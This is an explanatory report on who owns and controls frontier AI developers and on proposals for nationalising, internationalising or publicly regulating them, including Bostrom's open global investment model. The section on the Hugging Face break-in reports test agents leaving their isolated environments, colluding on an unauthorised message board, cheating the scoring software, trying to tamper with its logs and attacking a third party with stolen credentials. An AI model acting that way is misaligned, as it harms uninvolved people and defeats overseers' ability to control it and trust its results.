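# Nationalising or internationalising the development of advanced AI

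## Who builds advanced AI now, and what owning or controlling it means

To nationalise or internationalise advanced AI is to move the development of the most capable AI systems from private companies to a state, or to several states acting together. These systems are general-purpose, meaning they can do many kinds of task. Most people who favour such a move expect them to become transformative, with effects on the economy and society comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Many also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can do, though authors differ on the exact threshold. Their proposals range from a government buying shares in an AI company to a treaty organisation that builds AI itself, and some of them would leave every company in private hands.

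### How a frontier model is made

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a developer needs to make an AI model: data, algorithms, computing power ("compute") and skilled people to combine them. Staff first design the model by choosing its general structure, its training data and settings such as how many times it will pass over each item. During training, thousands of specialised chips in large data centres run the data through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training takes more compute than any other part of development. The developer then enhances the model, for instance by having people rate its answers and training it further towards the answers they prefer.

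To release a model, a company usually runs many copies of it on chips it owns or rents, and customers use them over the internet. A company can also publish the weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run the model.

Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI because they are physical, a handful of firms dominate key steps in making them, and whoever has them can shut others out. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, as Sastry and colleagues point out, and anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. A government that takes over a data centre therefore gains real control over future training, but it loses exclusive control of a finished model once somebody leaks or steals the weights.

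### The companies and their owners

A frontier company is a firm that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. In December 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from three American companies: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and SpaceX's AI division compete with them. Chinese companies make the best models whose weights anyone can download, which are some months behind the strongest models.

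Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the company's five classes of stock, based on its filing. Public buyers get Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1% and has no claim on profits. A holding company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

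Another single share, Class T, belongs to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and lets the trustees elect a majority of the board. The four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trustees have no financial interest in the company that could sway them. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a design in which a large enough majority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees, at least at the start. The majority required was to grow over time.

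Anthropic's biggest outside investors, Amazon and Google, have no votes. At the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Together they have invested roughly $51 billion. They also rent computing capacity to Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Both companies resell Claude to their cloud customers for a fee, and both sell rival models. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

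OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its business is now run by OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. When the company adopted this structure in October 2025, the foundation had a 26% stake, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. These stakes have probably changed, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and, reportedly, another $11 billion in November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It plans to list its shares in 2027. It has reportedly committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres.

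The foundation has complete power over the company on paper, but in practice the two boards have nearly the same members. At the restructuring, all but one of the foundation's directors also took seats on the company's board, and OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the foundation's board.

Google develops Gemini in-house, so investors can buy a stake in it only by buying shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes at Meta with under 15% of the shares. SpaceX gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it listed in June 2026.

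### Six decision rights

People who argue about who should "control" AI often mean different things. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word "nationalization" hides the more precise questions of who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access and who has the last word. With the choice of what to train and the claim on profits added, that makes six rights:

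- Who decides what to train. At present the developer's managers do, as far as their chips allow. Anthropic has warned investors that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs, or those of its competitors, ahead of Anthropic's.
- Who holds the model weights. Developers of the leading American models keep them secret. A developer that publishes its weights gives this right to everyone and cannot take it back.
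- Who decides on release. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software.
- Who may use the system, and for what. Anthropic let the US government use Claude for lawful national-security work with two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War clashed with the company in early 2026 over whether a supplier may draw such lines.
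- Who receives the profit. OpenAI's investors could once earn at most 100 times their stake, with the rest going to the nonprofit; Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the 2025 restructuring removed the cap. Suppliers take a large share before any profit reaches shareholders. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, as Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported.
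- Who can stop it. A board can halt a training run or withdraw a model, and whoever appoints the board can replace directors who refuse. Courts can order a company to stop breaking the law. How far a government may go beyond that is the least settled of the six.

Laws and contracts allocate some of these rights in advance, but they cannot cover every case. Economists use the term residual control rights for the right to decide whatever no law or contract has settled. Suppose a landlord lets a flat. The lease fixes the rent, the notice period and whether the tenant may keep a dog, but does not mention knocking two rooms into one. The tenant may offer to pay for the work, but the landlord decides, because the landlord owns the flat. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts (Nobel Prize, *Popular information*, 2016), treats this right as the core of ownership.

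The idea fits AI well because many of a new model's capabilities come as a surprise, and a contract signed before training can hardly provide for them. In 2026 the US government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, after officials came to believe that users could bypass its safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The holder of the residual right was in dispute. The Cairo Review concludes that nobody had clear authority to decide, and that the company, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised.

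Transferring residual control to a new owner also has a drawback. In UBS's *Oliver S. Hart*, Hart describes a mine that is sold. The buyer can take advantage of the former owner, who then has less reason to think up improvements. Hart adds that a government can pay for an activity without owning the business that carries it out. Both points apply to a state deciding whether to buy an AI company or contract with it.

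### Ownership without control, and control without ownership

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have no votes except where the law requires them. By Hart's definition they hardly own it, because they have a claim on its value but very little residual control. The same would be true of a government that bought shares. If it bought every Class A share in Anthropic, it would have 49.9% of the votes, and the founders could outvote it with their single share whenever they agreed among themselves. The trustees would still choose most of the board. Such a stake could earn the public a lot of money but would give it almost no say in how the company is run.

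Control with little or no ownership is just as common. Anthropic's founders and the trust govern the company through the Class F and Class T shares, which carry no right to its profits. The OpenAI Foundation chose all of OpenAI Group's directors while holding about a quarter of the stock. The US government restricted Fable 5 without owning any of Anthropic. China relies even more on control without ownership, in an approach the Cairo Review calls "state steering". The authorities shape what private AI companies do through registration rules, procurement, the allocation of compute and informal guidance, so they have little need to seize them.

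A company can also gain influence through a business relationship. Amazon's cloud arm reportedly alerted US officials to the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5. If so, Amazon affected the model's release through its role as host, even though its 14.6% stake in Anthropic gave it no power to do so.

### The range of arrangements

In this report, nationalisation means a state taking full or controlling ownership of AI companies or their assets. Under soft nationalisation, the companies stay private, but the state gains increasing control over them through rules, contracts and pressure. A public option is AI that a public body builds and runs alongside private firms, without taking them over.

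Under internationalisation, several states jointly own or control AI development. They might set up a joint international project, in which one organisation under several governments develops AI. Such a project is exclusive if its founders forbid comparable development anywhere else. Or they might agree on an international control regime, which consists of limits on AI development and checks that everyone keeps to them. Such a regime doesn't require a joint body to build anything.

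The table gives the typical holder of each right under seven arrangements. Actual proposals vary, and several mix the rows.

| Arrangement | Who decides what to train | Who holds the weights | Who decides on release | Who decides on users and uses | Who receives the profit | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm under general law | The firm | The firm | The firm | The firm, within general law | Shareholders | The firm; courts, if it breaks the law |
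| Licensed private firm | The firm, within its licence | The firm, under security rules | The firm, with the regulator's consent | The firm, within licence conditions | Shareholders | The firm; the regulator, by suspending the licence |
| Public shareholding | The firm's board; the state has a say only if its shares carry votes | The firm | The firm's board | The firm, within general law | Shareholders, including the state | The board; the state only with a controlling stake |
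| Public option | The public body for its own models; private firms for theirs | Each developer | Each developer | Each developer, for its own system | The public, from the public system; shareholders, from private ones | The government for the public system; private firms and courts for the rest |
| Government-run project | The government | The government | The government | The government | The treasury, after any contractors' fees | The government |
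| Joint international project | The member states, through a governing board | The joint organisation | The governing board | The member states, by agreed rules | The member states, in agreed shares | The member states, by their voting rule; in practice also the state that hosts the computers |
| International control regime | Firms or governments, within agreed limits | Each developer, under any agreed security rules | Each developer, within agreed limits | Each developer, within national law and agreed limits | Each developer's owners | Each state on its own territory, under the agreement |

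Soft nationalisation has no row of its own because it moves a firm from one row to another. A state can begin with a private firm under general law and take over the owners' rights one at a time, with the profit column usually changing last. The United States has begun this process. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which companies give the government access to new models for 30 days before release, and rejected licensing for frontier models. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives already think officials expect early access, which would put the country between the first row and the second.

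Two of the rows overlap with others. A public shareholding large enough to control the board is nationalisation, even if the government doesn't call it that. An exclusive joint international project also takes a right away from outsiders, because it decides what they may not train. An international control regime can be combined with any other row. Its member states could leave development to private firms, run their own national projects, or do some of each.

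## The argument that private control lacks public accountability

Supporters of national and international AI projects object to private control for much the same reason. A few companies make decisions that could change everyone's life, and most of the people affected have no way to correct them. The technology writers Schneier and Sanders, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that the founders of both companies set out to protect the public from corporate AI, but market incentives turned the companies into ordinary corporations. They want the US government to take over both if investors abandon them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint project of the United States and its allies, which he thinks could be more legitimate than a project run by large technology companies or by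 one state.

### The argument in steps

The shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI will have large effects on nearly everyone, including people who never use it.
2. A few executives, directors and investors make the decisions that shape those effects.
3. A company that holds back for the sake of safety loses ground to rivals that do not.
4. Governments know less about the systems than the companies they regulate.
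5. The people affected therefore cannot correct the companies' decisions, even through their governments.
6. People whom a decision affects deeply should have some means of correcting it.
7. The present arrangement is therefore unjust, and somebody should change it.

Steps 1 to 5 are empirical claims, which evidence can support or undermine. Step 6 is a moral claim, and without it the others only describe how things are.

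The claim about effects is partly a forecast. If AI turned out to matter about as much as spreadsheet software, few people would want a public say in how companies develop it. Schneier and Sanders are unusual in favouring public ownership even though they regard the goal of AGI as fanciful. They think the existing products are too useful to the public to be lost if the companies disappear.

It is easier to show that decisions are concentrated among a few people and companies. Founders hold most of the votes at Anthropic and Meta. Belfield estimated in 2024 that rules for frontier AI would need to cover only five to ten companies worldwide.

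Competition can lead to racing, in which developers cut back on safety for fear of falling behind a rival. Suppose two companies could each spend two more months testing a new model. Both might prefer waiting together to releasing early together. But a company that waits alone loses customers, and a company that expects its rival to release early has little reason to wait. It is uncertain how strong this pressure is in practice. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in 2026 and is still one of the leading developers, so holding back is not always ruinous.

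Belfield wrote that until recently governments learned of a cutting-edge model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. The American early-access scheme of June 2026 narrows this information gap, but it is voluntary.

The moral step resembles what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Taken literally, the principle is too demanding. A carmaker that closes a factory affects a whole town, but most people do not think the town should have a vote. Defenders can limit the principle to effects that are severe, hard to reverse and impossible to avoid by switching to another company. Some also claim that the public has a stake in the ownership of AI because companies built it from everyone's work. The limited principle requires only some means of correction. A court or a regulator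 might be enough, provided that outsiders can find out what a company is doing, demand reasons for it and force a change before the damage is done.

### OpenAI's board and its mission

OpenAI is a good test of the argument because its founders wanted it to serve a mission rather than its investors. In its April 2018 charter, it declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and promised that if another safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. When OpenAI began taking money from investors in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control of the business and the investors got no vote on who ran it.

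On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors used that control to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave few details. Within days more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

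Neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote on who should be OpenAI's chief executive. They prevailed because OpenAI was worth little without its researchers, who could carry on the same work at another company. Many of the researchers also owned stakes in OpenAI and would soon have a chance to sell them at a valuation of $86 billion. The directors had the formal right to choose the chief executive, but using it would probably have destroyed OpenAI.

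This is weaker evidence that profit defeated safety than it may seem. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman. It did not find that product safety or the pace of development had been a reason. The directors might also have kept more of the staff on their side if they had explained their decision. Still, the public would have had no say even if the directors had won, because they chose their own successors and nobody outside could have voted them out.

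State officials had more success. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left its nonprofit with shares in the business but no control over it. Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* had already urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status. One complaint was that the company no longer published details of how it trained its models. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, more than fifty organisations then petitioned Bonta to halt the conversion until the charity's assets, worth up to $300 billion, were back in nonprofit hands.

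In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed that its nonprofit would stay in control. Both officials allowed a revised restructuring that October. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also obtained a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on reporting by POLITICO.

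So outsiders did correct a major decision by a frontier company before it took effect. How much they achieved is disputed. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, argues that the agreement failed to protect the nonprofit's mission or its money, and has asked Bonta to reopen it. The method is also hard to repeat. Bonta could intervene because a state attorney general supervises charitable assets, and AI developers that never belonged to a charity, such as Google, Meta and SpaceX, have no such assets to supervise.

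OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so in principle a court could hold their directors to the stated mission. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, stock worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, so a single investor with $2 million of its stock could sue. Somebody who lost a job or suffered a cyberattack because of its models would have to rely on other laws.

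### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running experimental models through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools and little human direction. Each agent was supposed to stay in its own isolated environment, but between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 of them used a shared, unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with its logs.

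About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, and reached five customer datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Neither Hugging Face nor its customers had agreed to bear the risks of the test.

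Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices as outside investigators of AI agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. OpenAI removed some information from their report. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the investigators' statement that, except where they noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

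But OpenAI set the terms of their work. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to these "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American air crashes, and suggested legislation if companies refused. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had itself called for companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the worst.

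State officials were able to investigate and sue OpenAI without its permission. A coalition of attorneys general demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls.

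Bonta's allegations closely match the steps of the accountability argument. In the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". According to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Bonta also accuses the company of having "put growth and speed ahead of safety". He alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If those figures are right, they support the claim that outsiders know too little, but they also suggest that a state investigation can obtain some of the missing information.

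OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major companies, which supports his first point. But the fact that the problem is industry-wide does little to justify letting each company decide for itself how carefully to test.

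The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The Unfair Competition Law allows a fine of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so if a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. A judge might instead count every customer whom OpenAI misled, which would make the total far larger. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, and these demands probably matter more than the fines.

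At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to users of ChatGPT, so the company is subject to the law, but legal action can come too late. Bonta's 2025 agreement, with its safety committee, was in force when the agents attacked, and he sued four months later. A remedy after the event may be good enough for a break-in that exposed five datasets. It would be worth much less after an irreversible accident, which is the kind that most worries supporters of the accountability argument.

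### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

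Unlike Bonta, the plaintiffs are private parties, so to sue under the Unfair Competition Law they must show that they have lost money or property. The harm they most fear has not happened. If they won anyway, they would disprove the claim that nobody outside the companies can stop the companies' work. This would still be an odd form of public control, because a judge would be using a law about business practices to decide whether five companies may keep building a technology that affects the whole world.

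### The cryptography disclosure

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards for cryptography that can withstand quantum computers.

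In the week before the announcement, on 30 November, Anthropic published a different finding, a theoretical attack on some of those new standards, after sharing it with outside cryptographers and the government. On 2 December US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography "currently in use". The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to the new standards faster. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's published research.

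Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that, with so little information available, people online speculated that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

Two private companies had decided to look for the weaknesses, and they had also decided whom to tell first and what to keep secret. But there is a strong case for what they did, because publishing a method of attack before defenders can respond would help criminals and hostile states. Researchers who find a flaw in widely used software normally report it privately first for the same reason. The companies also consulted the government on "what to disclose and when", so after their first report they were no longer deciding alone. *The world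 is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies and the White House as coordinating their statements on 5 December.

Much depended on the companies' goodwill, which is a weakness. Their statement mentions no legal duty to report the findings. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, referred instead to commitments they had made in an accord with the White House. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this without the dates. The companies also used the statement to argue against restrictions on such research, though the public could not examine the findings behind that argument.

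People outside the United States had even less say. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but referred journalists to the NSA when they asked who had made it and why the details were secret.

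If the American government had owned the two companies, this would probably not have changed. The government would have had the same reasons for secrecy and perhaps one more, because an intelligence agency can use an unpublished weakness to read other countries' messages.

### From the gap to public ownership

Together, the cases support a weaker version of step 5. Outsiders can correct a frontier company's decisions, but they usually act after the event, and often with information that the company has chosen to give them. They also have to use laws written for charities, shareholders and ordinary commerce. This gap in accountability grows more serious as the technology becomes more powerful and less reversible.

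This argument supports state ownership of AI companies only if people could correct a public owner more easily than they can correct a private firm through the law, and none of these cases tests that. Governments could also narrow the accountability gap without changing who owns the companies. Belfield's first proposals would require companies to notify the government before large training runs, open their data centres to audits and eventually obtain approval before releasing a high-risk model. Rules that applied to every competitor would also reduce the disadvantage a company faces for holding back, at least against rivals in the same country.

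The argument also fits some forms of public ownership better than others. If everyone deeply affected by AI should have a way to correct its developers, an American takeover would give one to only about 4% of the world's people. Someone who thinks a government answers chiefly to its own citizens may accept that, but anyone who takes "everyone" literally has reason to prefer an international arrangement, or at least to want other countries to have a say in what the US government does as owner.

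## The case for private development under public rules

The strongest defence of private AI development rests on the fact that a government can regulate a company without owning it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom works out a version of this defence in detail in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He proposes that companies go on developing AGI while investors all over the world own them and governments set the rules. He doesn't claim great confidence in the idea, but he wants people to be able to compare it with the better-known proposals for national and international projects.

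### Open global investment

In the fullest version, a company that Bostrom calls AGI Corp would list its shares in the United States. Anyone in the world could buy them, including sovereign wealth funds and foreign governments, even rival ones. A cap, perhaps 20%, would limit the combined holdings of any single country. Ideally, charities with a mission to benefit all of humanity would hold a significant part of the company. Its charter would also set higher standards for the board than is usual at a large corporation, such as more frequent meetings and resources for internal oversight.

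The shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's example every share has a claim on profits, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, while only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, so votes would reward joining the framework. Founders might also receive Class C shares. Control could then be far more concentrated than profits. With these illustrative numbers, if a company issued 990 Class A shares and 10 Class C shares, the Class C holders would own 1% of the company and cast 91% of the votes.

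Without owning any of the company, the United States, as host, could ban unsafe products, vet technical staff and halt work on more advanced models until the company met US safety standards. But it would give up some of its current powers by promising not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

Bostrom prefers this arrangement mainly because property law already exists and has survived many tests, whereas a new international body would have to build trust from nothing. Wide ownership would also give powerful people at home and abroad a personal reason to defend the company's independence. Rival states could invest in the leading project instead of trying to beat or sabotage it. He accepts that shareholding would not currently persuade them to give up their own AI efforts. For instance, the United States might refuse to sell its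 most capable systems abroad, which would leave a Chinese shareholder with dividends but without the technology.

Bostrom described the situation in mid-2025 as an imperfect version of his model. Alphabet and Meta had public shareholders, as did the main chip designers, chip manufacturers and data-centre operators. OpenAI and Anthropic were private, but large investors from friendly countries could probably negotiate a stake. SpaceX and Anthropic have since listed their shares, and OpenAI plans to. This brings ownership closer to his model, but control has hardly changed because Anthropic's founders can still outvote its public shareholders.

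### One company or several

Bostrom describes a version with several companies (OGI-N) and a version with one (OGI-1), and favours neither. In OGI-1, the government would give a single company, AGI Corp, a long lead. It could subsidise the company, exempt it from competition law, restrict rivals' access to advanced chips or refuse to give rivals a licence. AGI Corp could also buy its rivals and merge them into its own project.

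The argument for a single company is that it would reduce racing, since a developer with a long lead has time to pause and test its safeguards. Competition also weakens each company's restraint, since when one company declines to sell a harmful product, another can sell it. But if AGI turns out to be much like earlier general-purpose technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices, and the case for a monopoly no longer holds.

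Only the version with several companies (OGI-N) is close to the status quo. To create the single-company version (OGI-1), the government would have to shut down the AI work of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic or force it into one firm, which would disrupt the industry almost as much as nationalisation. OGI-1 therefore offers the safety benefits of a coordinated project but lacks most of the model's practical appeal, which comes from OGI-N.

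### Protecting investors from the state

A state would be tempted to expropriate an AI company with enormous profits, usually by seizing it without paying its full value, especially if voters blamed the company for lost jobs. American defence companies protect themselves partly by spreading their factories across important political districts. AI companies employ few people relative to their value, so Bostrom thinks they will need allies among their shareholders instead.

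He argues that American law protects shareholders better than it protects the other parties to a treaty. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and foreign owners can sue for it in American courts. But Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law. After the Second World War, Britain learned how weak an agreement with Washington could be. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in writing to keep cooperating on atomic energy, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology the two countries had developed together.

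But the Fifth Amendment still lets the government take the company if it pays for it, and emergency laws already let the United States freeze foreigners' assets. Bostrom therefore suggests physical protection as well. The company could keep some data centres and copies of its model weights abroad. Or it could build its American data centres to run only while enough countries keep sending them signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed messages from four of them, any six countries could shut the data centres down by staying silent.

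The US government would probably not accept this. It already caps foreign ownership of some defence-related companies and strips foreign investors of voting rights, so it is unlikely to let foreign governments switch off its most important computers. Keeping model weights in more countries would also give thieves more places to steal them from. The host country is therefore least likely to allow the measures that would most reassure foreign investors.

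### Bostrom's inequality comparison

Bostrom disputes the common assumption that public ownership spreads the benefits of a technology more widely than private ownership. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Economists calculate it by plotting the share of the total held by the poorest fraction of people, for every fraction from 0 to 1. The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B, where B is the area under that curve.

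Suppose the United States nationalises AGI and every American has an equal stake. Americans are 4.2% of the world's people, and the other 95.8% own nothing. The Lorenz curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then climbs in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, which is 0.021, so the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958.

Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which would make open investment slightly more equal. Standard databases do not measure this, so he starts from the coefficient for global wealth, 0.889, and raises it a little because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but about 35% of all wealth.

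The estimate matters because the gap is so small. If a fraction q of the world's people own shares, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is g, the coefficient for the whole world is 1 − q(1 − g). With g at 0.8, Bostrom's upper estimate of 0.92 requires 40% of the world's people to own shares, directly or through a fund or pension. If only 20% do, the coefficient is 0.96, and the advantage over nationalisation disappears.

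The worldwide figure also doesn't show who would gain. Among Americans alone, the nationalised project has a Gini coefficient of zero. An American who owns no shares would do better under that project, while a German with a pension fund would do better under open investment. Someone in a poor country who owns nothing would get no direct stake from either, unless a government or charity bought shares for them. A government elected by Americans has little reason to base its choice on the worldwide figure.

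We could infer little about control even from a reliable figure. Whoever holds a majority of a company's votes can usually decide alone, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta, so influence does not rise evenly with wealth. Many small investors own shares through funds and cast no votes themselves. According to a 2017 study that Bostrom cites, the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about 25% of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500. Bostrom compares these managers to elected representatives, but a fund's investors do not have one vote each as citizens do. Their influence is proportional to their money, and they mostly exercise it by moving that money elsewhere.

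Nationalisation does not guarantee equal influence either. Harry Truman, Roosevelt's vice-president, did not know about the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, until Roosevelt died. So Bostrom's assumption that every American would have an equal say in a nationalised project is generous, as he acknowledges.

Bostrom expects taxes to increase open investment's advantage, but this depends on which government collects them. Suppose a company that is 40% foreign-owned makes $100 in profit, pays $21 in American corporate tax and distributes the rest. The foreign shareholders receive $31.60, which their own governments can tax, and the other $68.40 stays in the United States. American tax therefore does a lot for poorer Americans and very little for the rest of the world, unless the American government spends it on foreign aid, which it could also do with the profits of a nationalised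 project. Bostrom concedes that American taxation gives other countries a reason to prefer a consortium of governments such as Intelsat, which ran a satellite network.

Taxation also conflicts with the promise to investors, because a government that has ruled out confiscatory taxes can redistribute less of the profit from AI when that profit is largest. Competition might spread the benefits further than tax does. If several companies undercut one another, much of the gain goes to their customers as lower prices, which the Gini coefficient of share ownership does not measure.

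### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Readers challenged the model on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom answered many of them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected that it would make founders and early investors extraordinarily rich even though, in Dai's view, they had made human extinction more likely. For that reason, Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the company listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

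Bostrom replied that these people had invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He said governments could still tax them more heavily, and gave the illustration of an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, a threshold that would affect almost nobody. Another reader suggested making companies liable for the risks they create and requiring them to insure against large claims. This would answer Dai's objection better than a tax on success, because a reckless company would pay more than a careful one.

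Other readers worried about power rather than money, because the people who run a company can use its products to serve themselves. One accused Elon Musk's xAI of biasing its chatbot Grok towards the Republican Party. Bostrom answered that government officials and the heads of charities also abuse their positions, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse. He doubted that academic research on corruption would settle the matter, and thought the answer might depend on how far one trusts the particular people likely to run a corporate or a government project.

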